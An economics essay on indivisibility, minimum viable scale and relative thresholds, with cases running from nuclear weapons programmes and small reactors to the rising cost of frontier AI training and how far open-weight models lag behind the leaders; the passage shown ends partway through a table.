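Lipsey (2017), in *A Reconsideration of the Theory of Non-Linear Scale Effects*, separated two meanings of "indivisible" that economists often confuse. A thing may be indivisible because it is useless if cut up after it is built, or because nobody can build a working version below a certain size. Almost any machine is indivisible in the first sense. An aeroplane cut in half is useless, for example, but a firm can still build a smaller aeroplane. Only the second sense matters to a firm copying a larger rival, because the copier starts from scratch.

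The economist Tjalling Koopmans used a pipeline as his example of indivisibility, since half the length of a pipeline does not carry half the oil. Lipsey objected that engineers can make a pipeline as short and as narrow as they like. This is true in general, but a pipeline from a particular oilfield to a port 500 kilometres away must be 500 kilometres long, so its minimum size depends on what its owner wants it to do.

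Some tasks also need spare units, because a unit under repair cannot do its job. France has four submarines that carry nuclear missiles, enough to keep at least one at sea at all times while the others train, rest their crews or undergo maintenance. A single submarine would provide less than a quarter of this protection, because it would spend part of each year in port, where an enemy could destroy it.

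Telephone services that use satellites in low orbits also have a large minimum size. The satellites are small and nearly identical, but each one passes out of view within minutes, so the service needs a whole constellation to give even one town a continuous signal. The company Iridium uses 66 satellites.

### Does indivisibility explain all economies of scale?

Nicholas Kaldor had already taken Bain's view of divisibility in 1934, and Koopmans defended it in 1957. If every machine, manager and worker could shrink to any size without loss, a small factory could be an exact miniature of a large one, with the same unit costs.

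Adam Smith described a pin factory that divides the work into about eighteen operations. Workers who each do only one or two of these make far more pins than workers who do them all, so specialisation seems to favour large factories even without an indivisible machine. Edwards and Starr (1987), in *A Note on Indivisibilities, Specialization, and Economies of Scale*, argued that this advantage still depends on an indivisible input, the worker.

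Their model has a series of production methods, and method k splits the job into k tasks. If X workers are spread evenly over the tasks, output is

y = X(bₖ/k)

where bₖ measures how productive the method is. Specialisation pays because bₖ/k rises with k. If labour were perfectly divisible, a workshop with one worker could assign an eighteenth of that worker to each of eighteen tasks and produce as much per head as a large factory. Once each task needs at least one whole worker, a workshop with five people can use five tasks at most. A fixed loss of time whenever a worker changes task has a similar effect, and Adam Smith himself gave this as one reason why specialisation pays.

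Edward Chamberlin opposed the whole approach in *Proportionality, Divisibility and Economies of Scale* (1948), treating divisibility and efficiency as separate matters. He argued that an input can be divided as finely as one likes and still work less well in small amounts, because a larger total allows more specialisation and a wider choice of equipment. Calling an input divisible only if small amounts of it are equally efficient makes the claim true by definition, and so uninformative.

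Lipsey found a circular argument in several textbooks. They define a process as indivisible if halving all its inputs more than halves its output, then cite indivisibility as the reason for increasing returns.

He also gave a simple case in which nothing is indivisible and size still pays. A square field enclosed by F metres of fence has an area of

A = (F/4)²

so 400 metres of fence enclose 10,000 square metres, and 40 metres enclose 100. A farmer with a tenth of the fence gets a hundredth of the pasture. There is no smallest field, and the disadvantage comes entirely from geometry. Kaldor eventually accepted reasoning of this kind. By 1972 he attributed some economies of scale to the three-dimensional nature of space, and he criticised Koopmans for the pipeline example.

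Chamberlin's side has the stronger argument. Engineering data also suggest that the savings from scale come from geometry and design. Lipsey reports an average cost exponent of 0.66 for a sample of 288 types of equipment, meaning that twice the capacity costs about 58% more. These machines came in a range of sizes, so the saving could not come from a lack of small ones.

The dispute affects what a small group can do about its disadvantage. If the disadvantage exists because nobody makes a small enough machine, an inventor can remove it by making one. Small steam engines wasted more heat than large ones, which favoured large factories. Electric motors lost efficiency only at very small sizes, and small workshops that made parts became competitive after electricity replaced steam. But a small field will always have less area per metre of fence than a large field of the same shape, so a small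 farmer can avoid that disadvantage only by finding a way to do without the fence.

### The rounding loss

Indivisibility can also hurt a group that has passed the threshold. Suppose a project requires T in resources and comes in one size. A group with 1.9T can run one project, but the remaining 0.9T, or 47% of its resources, is too little for a second and sits idle. A group with 2T has only about 5% more resources and can run twice as many projects.

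In general, a group that holds x times the threshold can run ⌊x⌋ projects, which is x rounded down to a whole number. The idle share is

(x − ⌊x⌋)/x

| Holding, as a multiple of the threshold | Projects | Share left idle |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 100% |
| 1.9 | 1 | 47% |
| 2.9 | 2 | 31% |
| 9.9 | 9 | 9% |
| 99.9 | 99 | 0.9% |

A group that runs n projects leaves less than 1/(n + 1) of its resources idle, so the loss is serious for groups near the threshold and trivial for groups far above it. The majority in the red and blue game suffered from the same effect.

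The 47% is an upper limit on the damage because it assumes that leftover resources have no other use. In the earlier example with holdings of 60, 35 and 5, the project made every remaining unit more productive, so nothing was idle. A group can also lend resources that it can't use itself.

The figure also assumes that the project's size is fixed. Lipsey showed that a firm that wants one and a half times the output of its best plant will often build plants of a less efficient size, or run them above or below their best rate. This costs a little more per unit but avoids a large idle remainder. The textbook author Hal Varian noted that such fractions matter only when a firm's output is small relative to the minimum scale. Economists have also proved that indivisibilities nearly average out in an economy with many participants, but this does not help a particular group that is just short of being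 able to carry out a second project.

### Absolute and relative thresholds

The critical mass of plutonium is an absolute threshold, so it did not increase when the United States became richer. If a project has such a threshold, a group with half the required resources can build it once everyone's resources double, even though the group's share of the world's resources stays the same.

A group cannot reach a relative threshold, however, by growing only as fast as the leader. Suppose a strategy succeeds only for groups that spend at least 80% as much as the leader. A group that spends 40% as much needs to double its spending relative to the leader's. If both double their budgets, it gets no closer. Similarly, a shareholder who wants majority control of a company needs more than half of the votes, however many shares the company issues.

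The same project can have both an absolute and a relative threshold. A crewed Moon landing requires a rocket powerful enough to carry people there and back, regardless of what rivals do. But the United States also wanted to get there before the Soviet Union, and Apollo's official goals included "preeminence in space", which is relative. A country that landed a crew in 1975 with half of Apollo's annual budget would have passed the absolute threshold but missed most of the prestige.

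### The cost of a bomb

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost $2.2 billion from 1942 to 1946, and Apollo cost $19.4 billion from 1960 to 1973. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* converts these sums to 2008 dollars and compares them with the American economy. The table's figures for North Korea come from other sources and are much less certain.

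| Programme | Total cost | Share of national income in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | $22 billion | 0.4% at its peak |
| Apollo | $98 billion | 0.4% at its peak |
| North Korean nuclear weapons | $1.1 billion to $1.6 billion over 50 years | about 2% |

The Korea Institute for Defense Analyses, a South Korean research body, estimated the North Korean total, as reported in The Citizen's *North Korea spends billions on developing nukes as people starve*. The estimate includes $600 million to $700 million for reactors, fuel plants and a uranium refinery, $200 million to $400 million for centrifuges and enrichment, and the cost of six test explosions.

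The 2% comes from the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN). Asia Business Daily's *North Korea Estimated to Spend $620 Million on Nuclear Development Last Year* describes the method. ICAN took an estimate that North Korea spends about 35% of its national income on defence and assumed that 6% of this goes to nuclear weapons. Multiplying the two gives 2.1% of national income, or $620 million in 2019.

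These figures are inconsistent, because at $620 million a year North Korea would spend the institute's entire 50-year total in less than three years. The two estimates may cover different things, since the institute's list consists mainly of plants and tests. ICAN's figure is also based on a chain of assumptions rather than a record of spending. VOA's *Less Than 1 Aircraft Carrier?* calls such numbers ballpark guesses at best.

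The main conclusion would still hold if the institute's estimate were far too low, though. VOA puts North Korea's defence budget at $7 billion to $10 billion, or about a quarter of the economy, which implies a national income of $28 billion to $40 billion. If the weapons cost ten times the institute's upper estimate, the programme would have taken about 1% of that income a year for 50 years, whereas a copy of the Manhattan Project at the American price would have taken more than half of one year's income.

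North Korea paid less partly because it came later. The Americans did not know which route to a bomb would work, so they built uranium plants in Tennessee and plutonium plants in Washington State at the same time. They first expected to spend about $148 million by 1944, but the final bill was fifteen times as much. By the time North Korea began, everyone knew that both routes worked. The Soviet Union had trained its early nuclear scientists, and it later obtained centrifuge technology from the network of Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. The Japan Times (2016) also lists virtually free labour as a saving. North Korea took decades, while the Manhattan Project needed about three years.

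North Korea's programme has produced a large arsenal. The Korea Times' *N. Korea typically estimated to have 80-120 nuclear weapons* (2026) reported that in August 2026 South Korea's defence minister cited a private estimate of 80 to 120 weapons, and Donald Trump gave a figure of 57. Asia News Network's *North Korea may already possess 150 nuclear warheads* (2025) reported that a researcher at the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses had put the number between 127 and 150.

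North Korea could not have bought the same security by matching its neighbours' conventional forces. CSIS's *The Other Side of the North Korean Threat* points out that South Korea's 2017 military budget of $35.7 billion was roughly as large as the North's entire economy. The threshold in a conventional arms race is relative to rivals' spending, and North Korea was far below it. The threshold for a basic nuclear deterrent is mostly absolute, because a few dozen warheads can deter an attack even though the United States has thousands, provided that some would survive a first strike and get past missile defences. That condition depends on rivals' capabilities, so the threshold could still rise.

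North Korea's case counts against the premise that a small group is below the minimum size of the strategies that matter. But North Korea is a state with an army and tens of billions of dollars in yearly income, and no family or ordinary company could have done the same. The influence it gained is also narrow. Its weapons make invasion very dangerous and attract the attention of American presidents, but it can't exchange them for computing power or whatever else it later wants, and they brought sanctions that reduced its trade.

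The minimum cost of Apollo is harder to estimate. Dreier, in *A new accounting for Apollo*, included the robotic missions and Gemini flights that prepared for it and arrived at $28 billion at the time, or $288 billion in 2019 dollars using an inflation index for space projects. To spend the same share of its economy as it did in the 1960s, the United States would have had to spend $702 billion. Only the $288 billion figure helps show whether a smaller country could afford a copy, because it estimates what the work would cost, while the $702 billion measures the burden the United States once accepted.

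A small country can reach the Moon for much less money if it sends a robot instead of astronauts. India landed one there in 2023 for roughly $75 million. That mission accomplished a different task from Apollo, and it counts as a smaller version of Apollo only if the goal is to collect scientific data rather than to put people on the Moon.

### One aircraft carrier

France has one aircraft carrier, the *Charles de Gaulle*. Refits from 2007 to 2008 and from 2017 to 2018 each lasted well over a year and left France without a carrier. French naval pilots kept in practice in 2018 by flying from an American carrier. France considered building a second carrier in the 2000s but abandoned the idea. It plans to replace the *Charles de Gaulle* with a single larger ship in the late 2030s.

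Suppose a carrier is available 65% of the time. Two carriers with staggered refits can cover every day of the year, barring accidents. One carrier covers 65% of the days for half the money, which is a good return if France wants to join coalition operations at times it chooses. A single carrier is worth far less against an opponent who can wait for the next refit.

The minimum viable fleet is therefore one ship for some purposes and two for others. France's choices are consistent with this. It pays for four missile submarines because a gap in its nuclear deterrent could be fatal, but it accepts gaps in its carrier force.

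France has a far larger economy than North Korea, but it has bought only part of what it takes to keep a carrier permanently available. Each country spends according to what it needs most. A group's total wealth is therefore a poor guide to which thresholds it has passed, because much depends on how many other things it wants to pay for.

### Many small units in place of one large one

If several small units can do the work of one large unit, a group can buy as many as it can afford, and the threshold disappears. Wilson, Grubler and colleagues (2020), in *Granular Technologies to Accelerate Decarbonization*, compared energy technologies on a scale from *granular* to *lumpy*. Granular technologies, such as solar panels and electric bicycles, come in small, cheap units, and people expand them by adding more. Engineers tend to expand lumpy technologies, such as nuclear power stations, by making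 each large, expensive unit bigger.

Wilson and colleagues plotted unit size or cost against nine measures of how easily a technology spreads and improves. Technologies with cheaper units tended to take less time to grow from 1% to 50% of their market, but unit cost accounted for only 22% of the variation. Cars are an exception. They are fairly small and cheap but spread slowly because they needed roads and a different way of life.

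Granular technologies also had higher *learning rates*, meaning their costs fell by a larger percentage with each doubling of experience. Experience is usually measured by total capacity, which mixes the benefits of practice with those of building bigger units. Wilson and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using the number of units, and unit size still accounted for about a third of the variation in learning rates. The IPCC, the United Nations panel on climate science, presents a similar pattern across 41 technologies.

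Two things probably help small units improve faster than large ones. A manufacturer that makes a million panels has far more chances to improve its product than a company that builds ten power stations. Small units also wear out sooner, so makers can apply what they have learned to the replacements.

The study also found a difference in financial risk. Across 350 electricity projects, larger hydroelectric, nuclear and thermal plants tended to have worse cost overruns. Larger wind farms tended to have smaller overruns, as did larger solar farms, which are built by repeating the same job many times.

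Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies why large projects fail, has reached similar conclusions from a database of more than 16,000 projects of many kinds. In *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), written with the journalist Dan Gardner, he reported these average cost overruns:

| Type of project | Average cost overrun |
|---|---|
| Solar power | 1% |
| Wind power | 13% |
| Fossil-fuel power stations | 16% |
| Hydroelectric dams | 75% |
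| Nuclear power | 120% |

Flyvbjerg recommends building large projects from standard modules, so that workers get faster with practice and parts of the project start earning money early. Unlike a half-built dam, which holds back no water, a half-built wind farm produces half of its planned electricity.

The overruns do not prove that modules keep projects on budget. Solar farms have no furnaces, no radioactive fuel and few moving parts, so they might be easy to build on budget even if each one were unique. Fossil-fuel power stations are large and indivisible but overran by only slightly more than wind farms. Experience, regulation and technical difficulty probably explain much of the gap between solar and nuclear overruns.

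Modular construction also helps a small group less than Flyvbjerg's advice might suggest. One of his examples is the Madrid metro, which added 131 kilometres of line and 76 stations between 1995 and 2003. The builders repeated a simple station design and ran several tunnelling machines at once. This made the metro cheaper and faster to build, but it still needed enough tunnel and stations to connect places where people wanted to go. Modular construction lowers a project's cost, but it removes the minimum viable size only if a few modules are useful without the rest.

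### Small nuclear reactors

Nuclear power is the hardest test of the idea because its plants have strong economies of scale and a poor record of learning. Wilson and colleagues give nuclear power a negative learning rate, meaning plants became more expensive as the industry gained experience. *Small modular reactors* are an attempt to change this. They produce up to about 300 megawatts each, compared with about 1,000 for an ordinary large reactor, and their designers hope to make most of the parts in factories.

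Small reactors start with a cost disadvantage. Phung's survey put the cost exponent for nuclear plants between 0.4 and 0.6. At 0.5, a 300-megawatt reactor would cost 1.8 times as much per kilowatt as a 1,000-megawatt one, if the scaling formula holds for plants that small. Builders have to make up the difference through experience. If each doubling of the number built cuts the cost by 20%, the seventh small reactor is as cheap per kilowatt as the large one. At 10% per doubling it takes about 50 reactors, and at 5% more than 3,000. If costs rise as more are built, small reactors never catch up. Simpler safety systems might offset part of the disadvantage by reducing costs in ways the formula does not include.

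The most advanced American project failed before construction began. NuScale, a reactor company, planned a plant in Idaho with six 77-megawatt modules. The customer was a group of small public utilities in Utah and neighbouring states, none of which could have bought a nuclear plant alone. In January 2023, the estimated cost rose from $5.3 billion to $9.3 billion, and the target electricity price rose from $58 to $89 per megawatt-hour, even after a large federal subsidy. The utilities had signed up for only about a quarter of the output. NuScale and its customer cancelled the project in November 2023.

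The plant would have cost about $20,000 per kilowatt. The two large reactors completed at the Vogtle plant in Georgia in 2023 and 2024, which were notorious for delays and overruns, cost about $35 billion in total, or $16,000 per kilowatt. The smaller plant would have cost nearly three-quarters less in total, but more than 25% more per kilowatt. The utilities could pool enough money to consider it, but most of them could buy electricity more cheaply elsewhere.

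In Canada, Ontario Power Generation is building the first of four 300-megawatt reactors at its Darlington site. The province approved the project in May 2025 with a budget of C$20.9 billion, or about C$17,400 per kilowatt. The first reactor accounts for C$6.1 billion of this, and shared works such as roads and tunnels account for another C$1.6 billion. That leaves about C$4.4 billion for each of the other three reactors, 28% less than for the first. The first reactor is due to supply electricity around the end of 2030, so as of 2026 there is no evidence on whether the later ones will achieve this saving.

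China began building Linglong One, a 125-megawatt reactor on the island of Hainan, in 2021. It completed an important round of pressure tests in October 2025, and its owner planned to start commercial operation in 2026. Of the two small nuclear plants that came into service earlier, Russia's floating plant with two 35-megawatt reactors took thirteen years to build, and China's 210-megawatt plant with a new type of gas-cooled reactor took eleven. Both were first attempts, which are usually slow, but neither is evidence that a smaller reactor is quick to build.

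Even a small reactor like those planned at Darlington is one of the most expensive objects a utility can buy, at C$6.1 billion for the first unit. Matching the capacity of a 1,000-megawatt plant takes about three of these reactors, or about 2.5 million 400-watt rooftop solar panels. Building three units allows very little of the repetition that made solar panels cheap.

### Which projects can shrink

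Solar panels, batteries and electric motors could be made small because their output adds up. A thousand panels produce a thousand times as much electricity as one, whoever owns them and wherever they are. Half-built bridges don't add up this way, and neither do amounts of plutonium below the critical mass held in separate countries. A project whose output adds up can still have strong economies of scale, but a group with little money can get some of the output.

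The small units also have to avoid a large penalty for their size. A solar cell converts the same fraction of sunlight whether it is on a calculator or in a desert power station. A reactor loses more neutrons when it is small, and it needs licences, guards and emergency plans that do not shrink in proportion to its output. Four reactors on one site can share these costs, which is one reason Ontario is building four together. But if a utility has to buy four small reactors to get a good price, its minimum project is again nearly as large as the one small reactors were supposed to let it avoid.

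A large project may have no small substitute. Wilson and colleagues found none for long-distance flights or for making steel and cement. Where a small version does exist, it can still depend on something large. Rooftop solar panels are more useful with a power grid, which somebody has to build and manage. Large numbers of small units are also harder to coordinate and keep secure.

The remaining condition is volume. Solar panels became cheap through mass production in factories that grew enormously. Wilson and colleagues cite a finding that larger factories explain more than a third of the fall in the cost of solar modules between 2001 and 2012. In American coal power, larger power stations explain almost three-quarters of the fall in costs from 1908 to 1970. Economies of scale matter in both industries, but in solar power they arise mostly at the manufacturer.

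Because solar panels are divisible, a household that wants electricity can copy a large utility at a tiny fraction of its size, paying a modest premium for each panel. A small country that wants the influence of a major panel supplier has a much harder task. China has more than 80% of the world's capacity at every main stage of panel manufacture, and a newcomer would have to match the costs of its factories, which still requires large-scale production.

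## Frontier training runs and thresholds set by rivals' spending

A newcomer to solar panel manufacture can at least find out what an efficient factory costs. In some industries, the price of entry depends on how much the existing firms decide to spend. A soft drink takes little equipment to make, but a new brand has to compete with companies that spend billions of dollars on advertising. If they double their advertising, the newcomer needs more money, even though the drink costs no more to make.

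Sutton (2007), in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure*, first published in 1991, used the term *endogenous sunk cost* for spending whose amount firms choose in order to beat their rivals. Technology, by contrast, sets the cost of an efficient flour mill. Endogenous sunk costs create a relative threshold, which depends on how much rivals spend. Developers of *frontier models*, the most capable AI models at a given date, seem to face such a threshold.

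### Why a larger market need not hold more firms

In a simple version of Sutton's model, customers spend a total of S on a product and N identical firms share the market. Each firm must sink F before it can sell anything. Competition leaves each firm with S/N² after running costs, so four firms each take a quarter of the sales and keep a quarter of that as profit. Firms enter until this profit only just covers the sunk cost:

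S/N² = F

If technology sets F, then N = √(S/F). A market 100 times as large has ten times as many firms, and each firm's market share is a tenth as large.

Now suppose that firms can buy quality, and that quality u costs F = u^β, where β describes how steeply the cost rises.

1. If one firm offers quality u and all the others offer v, its profit before the sunk cost is S(1 − 1/(1/(N−1) + u/v))². When u equals v, this is S/N², as before.

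2. Each firm raises its quality until a little more would cost as much as it brought in. When all firms offer the same quality, this happens at 2S(N−1)²/N³ = βF.

3. Firms still enter until S/N² = F. Putting S/N² in place of F in the previous equation and cancelling S leaves (N−1)²/N = β/2.

The number of firms depends only on β. If β is 4.5, there are four firms in a market of any size.

| Customers' total spending | Firms, if the sunk cost is fixed at $1 billion | Firms, if they choose quality | Sunk cost per firm, if they choose quality |
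|---|---|---|---|
| $16 billion | 4 | 4 | $1 billion |
| $160 billion | 12 | 4 | $10 billion |
| $1,600 billion | 40 | 4 | $100 billion |

When firms choose the quality of their products, they spend more in a larger market. A group with $1 billion could have been one of the four firms in the smallest market, but it would need 100 times as much in the largest.

The model also gives an exact relative threshold. If one of the four firms offers less than two-thirds of the others' quality, it sells nothing. With β at 4.5, this happens when it spends less than about 16% as much as each of the others. A firm that spends 1% as much gets 36% of their quality, so it gets far more quality per dollar than they do but still sells nothing.

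This result assumes that all firms have the same running costs. Firms in the model compete on quality per dollar of running cost, so the firm that spends 1% as much could still win some customers if it could serve them for about half what its rivals pay.

Sutton tested the theory on twenty food and drink industries in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. In six of them, including salt, sugar and flour, firms advertised little, and some of the larger markets had many small firms. In the industries that advertised heavily, such as soft drinks and breakfast cereals, a few firms held a substantial share even in the largest markets. Economists later found a similar difference between American restaurants and newspapers. Large cities have far more restaurants than small ones but not many more newspapers, though the newspapers are better.

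The theory predicts only a lower bound on concentration, so a market for salt can still have few firms for other reasons, such as a cartel or a state monopoly. Heavy spending on research does not always lead to concentration. Sutton later studied flowmeters, which measure the flow of liquids and gases. Their makers do a lot of research, but different customers need different kinds of meter, so a firm that outspends its rivals on one kind takes few customers from makers of the others.

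### How well frontier AI fits

Much of what AI developers spend on research is sunk, because a failed experiment has no resale value. The spending also rises as the market grows. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had 14 times as much revenue as in the first half of 2025 and spent about five times as much on research and development, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing power in 2026. This is roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. Epoch AI identified five developers at the frontier of computing power in late 2025.

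Rivalry partly explains this growth. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company as claiming that it will lose to its rivals unless its AI learns to improve itself. Marciniak (2026) adds in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* that large fixed costs favour firms that can reserve scarce capacity years in advance.

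But frontier AI departs from Sutton's model. Spending on computer chips is not fully sunk, because an owner can rent them to someone else. SpaceX, which owns one of the five frontier developers, rents some of its data centre capacity to Anthropic and Google. Developers also spend investors' money well before customers arrive, so current spending reflects hopes about the market as much as its size. If those hopes are wrong, spending could fall and lower the threshold.

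AI development differs most from Sutton's model in that developers learn from one another. In the model, a firm gains nothing from a rival's advertising, but a new AI method can benefit every developer that finds out about it, which makes following the leaders cheaper than leading.

It is also unclear whether the market for AI models will be concentrated, like soft drinks, or fragmented, like flowmeters. One general model can write software, translate contracts and answer medical questions, so a developer that improves it can take customers from many kinds of rival at once. This favours concentration, but customers with simple tasks may care more about price than quality, which leaves room for cheaper models.

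### What a frontier model costs

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, studied 41 models that were among the ten largest by training compute at release. The cost of the final training run, which produces the released model after developers have tried out their methods in experiments, grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016 (90% confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9).

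The estimated cost of a model varies greatly with what one includes. These are the paper's figures for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023:

| Costs included | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Final run: use of the hardware, and energy | $40 million |
| Experiments and final run: use of the hardware | $90 million |
| Purchase of the hardware for the final run | $800 million |

Chips lose about 28% of their value each year as better ones appear. For each run, Cottier and colleagues counted only the value the chips lost during that run, so the final run costs a twentieth as much as the hardware. A developer that owns its chips can reuse them, but it must first raise the $800 million. Renting avoids this outlay but costs more per hour, and estimates based on cloud rental prices were about twice as high as those based on ownership.

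Staff are the other large expense. For GPT-4 and three other models, researchers and engineers accounted for an estimated 29% to 49% of the development cost, including equity. Hardware made up 47% to 64% and energy 2% to 6%. These estimates leave out data centre buildings and the purchase of training data. OpenAI credited 25 contributors on GPT-3 and 284 on GPT-4.

At that growth rate, a final run would cost $1 billion by the start of 2027. More recent figures suggest that final runs are only a small part of a developer's spending. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that only about 10% of this paid for the final runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. AIgazine, an online magazine, reports Epoch AI's estimate that the final run of GPT-4.5, the most expensive of the released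 models, cost about $400 million. This is close to the earlier trend, since two years of growth by a factor of 2.4 a year would take GPT-4's $40 million to $230 million, and using rental prices would roughly double that figure.

Cottier and colleagues estimated that developing a model took 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as its final run, whereas OpenAI's research compute in 2024 was ten times as much. The lower ratio covers work on a single model and is based partly on the development of GPT-3 and two similar models, while the higher one covers everything OpenAI tried that year, including research for future models. A group that wants to stay at the frontier has to pay for that research too, unless it can learn the results from someone else.

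The 2026 figures are larger again. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of the year. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went on training, research and the company's own use of Claude. Serving paying customers cost $2.38 billion.

Anthropic has also promised to spend much more, although the total is uncertain and the company redacted it in its public filing. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives one figure. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (IBTimes UK) cites two others, $518 billion from Reuters and $807 billion from MarketWatch, which are based on different documents and definitions. Reuters reported that Anthropic must pay about 80% of the $518 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, so the company has committed that share before earning the revenue to cover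 it.

There seems to be no public estimate of training compute for any leading closed model from 2026. A table Epoch AI published in May 2026 has no figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 or Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table labels its figures for two 2025 models, GPT-5 and Grok 4, "speculative".

Growth in final runs may also have slowed for a time. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used about 100 times as much training compute for each whole-numbered GPT generation as for the one before, until GPT-5 broke the pattern. The company was still acquiring more computers, so it could return to larger runs. The factor of 2.4 a year therefore describes the years to 2023 well, but it is an unreliable basis for estimating the cost of a final run in 2026.

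### What 1% of a frontier budget buys

A group with 1% of OpenAI's 2026 compute budget would have about $500 million. If it divided this as OpenAI did in 2024, it would spend about $360 million on research, including $36 million on final training runs, which is nearly what GPT-4's final run cost.

The price of a given amount of computing falls by a factor of about 1.4 a year, or 3.6 over four years. Even allowing for the higher cost of renting, $36 million would now pay for a run about one and a half times as large as GPT-4's. Training methods have also improved a lot since 2022, so the model would be considerably more capable than GPT-4.

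A training run differs from a bridge or a bomb because a small one still produces a working model. Capability rises gradually with compute, with no obvious minimum viable size near the frontier. A group with 1% of the leader's budget can do the same kind of work, but its model has to compete with one that cost far more to build.

Few groups, however, have even 1% of OpenAI's budget. A university laboratory with $5 million has 0.01%. One per cent of the cost of GPT-4.5's final run is $4 million, about as much as the hardware cost of developing GPT-3, including experiments. At the median pay that Cottier and colleagues assumed, $4 million would cover twelve researchers for a year, with nothing left for computers.

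### How long a small group has to wait

A group that can't afford a frontier model today may be able to afford an equally capable one later. The *catch-up lag* is the time this takes. Suppose a capability costs C when it first appears, and the cost then falls by a factor of d each year. After t years it costs C/dᵗ. A group with a fraction f of the original cost can afford it when

t = ln(1/f)/ln(d)

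For a group with 1% of the cost, this is ln(100)/ln(d).

If the group's own budget grows by a factor of g each year, the lag is shorter:

t = ln(1/f)/(ln(d) + ln(g))

In the last column of the table, g is 2.4, the historical growth of frontier training costs. The small group's budget then grows as fast as the leaders' and stays at 1% of theirs.

| Yearly fall in cost (d) | Lag with 10% of the cost | Lag with 1% | Lag with 1%, growing 2.4 times a year |
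|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 2.3 years |
| 6 | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 1.7 years |
| 10 | 1.0 year | 2.0 years | 1.4 years |

A group with 1% of the leader's budget is twice as many years behind as a group with 10%, because its budget is smaller than the leader's by two factors of ten instead of one. If d and g stay constant, a group that keeps the same fraction of the leader's budget stays the same number of years behind.

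The right value of d depends on whether the group wants to train a model or use one. For training, d combines cheaper hardware with better methods. With hardware alone, d would be only 1.4 a year, and a group that can afford 1% of the cost would wait 14 years. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that better methods halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, a factor of 2.8 a year. Together, hardware and methods give a d of about 3.9 and a lag of 3.4 years. The estimated halving time ranges from 5 to 14 months, so the lag could be anywhere from 2.3 to 5 years.

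Small groups may not get the full benefit of better methods. Epoch AI points out in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that some inventions save more compute in large training runs than in small ones. One is the Transformer, the design behind most current language models.

Estimates that costs fall by a factor of 10 or more a year usually measure the price of using a model. In *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025), Epoch AI found that the price of a fixed level of performance had fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task. These figures don't show how quickly the cost of training falls, because a price includes the seller's profit, and a developer can lower the cost of use by spending more on training, for example by training a small model for longer.

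The cost of training a model and the cost of using it can diverge widely. The UK's AI Security Institute tests how well models can attack computer systems, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares prices on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese model released five months later, cost $0.28. This 45-fold fall in price doesn't mean that training such a model became 45 times cheaper.

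### How far behind the followers are

The best evidence on actual lags comes from *open-weight models*, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that others can run and modify them. Epoch AI compares these with closed models on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists comparisons of cyber and visual reasoning results.

| Comparison | Lag |
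|---|---|
| Open-weight and closed models, general capability, as of October 2025 (Epoch AI) | 3 months |
| The same, January to May 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| Chinese and American models, general capability, since 2023 (Epoch AI) | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Open-weight and closed models, cyber tasks, January to September 2025 (AISI) | 6 to 10 months |
| The same, mid-2026 (AISI) | 4 to 7 months |
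| Open-weight and closed models, cyber tasks, October 2026 (Epoch AI) | 6 to 7 months |
| Open-weight and closed models, furniture assembly puzzles, September 2026 (Epoch AI) | About 7 months |

All these lags are much shorter than the 3.4 years the formula gives for a group that can spend 1% of the cost. Even a group that can spend 10% would be 1.7 years behind at the same value of d. It would be only four months behind if the cost of a fixed capability fell a thousandfold each year.

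Some of the difference comes from the measurements. The four-month lag corresponds to about 8 points on the Capabilities Index. GPT-5.5 also scores about 8 points above GPT-5, but OpenAI released it more than eight months later. Because the frontier moves in jumps, the same gap in capability can correspond to different lags. Release dates can also hide part of a lead, since developers may finish a model well before they announce it. Models can do better on public tests than on unfamiliar work if their developers trained them with those tests in mind.

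The figures also track the best open-weight model at any given time, so they understate the lag of a typical follower. In a simulated attack on a company network, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, got as far as a closed model released less than seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and had not been at the frontier.

Followers can also shorten their lag without coming close to the newest models. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), written by UK AISI and CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, covers a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps of the simulated attack, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. On a separate set of 41 flaws in the software behind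 the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the program, while the leading models did so in 20 cases on average.

### Are the followers small?

The followers have far less compute than the leaders. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers Zhipu AI and MiniMax combined. The followers' training runs are also smaller. This table uses Epoch AI's figures and counts training compute in units of 10²⁴ arithmetic operations.

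| Model | Release | Training compute | Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 21 | 126 |
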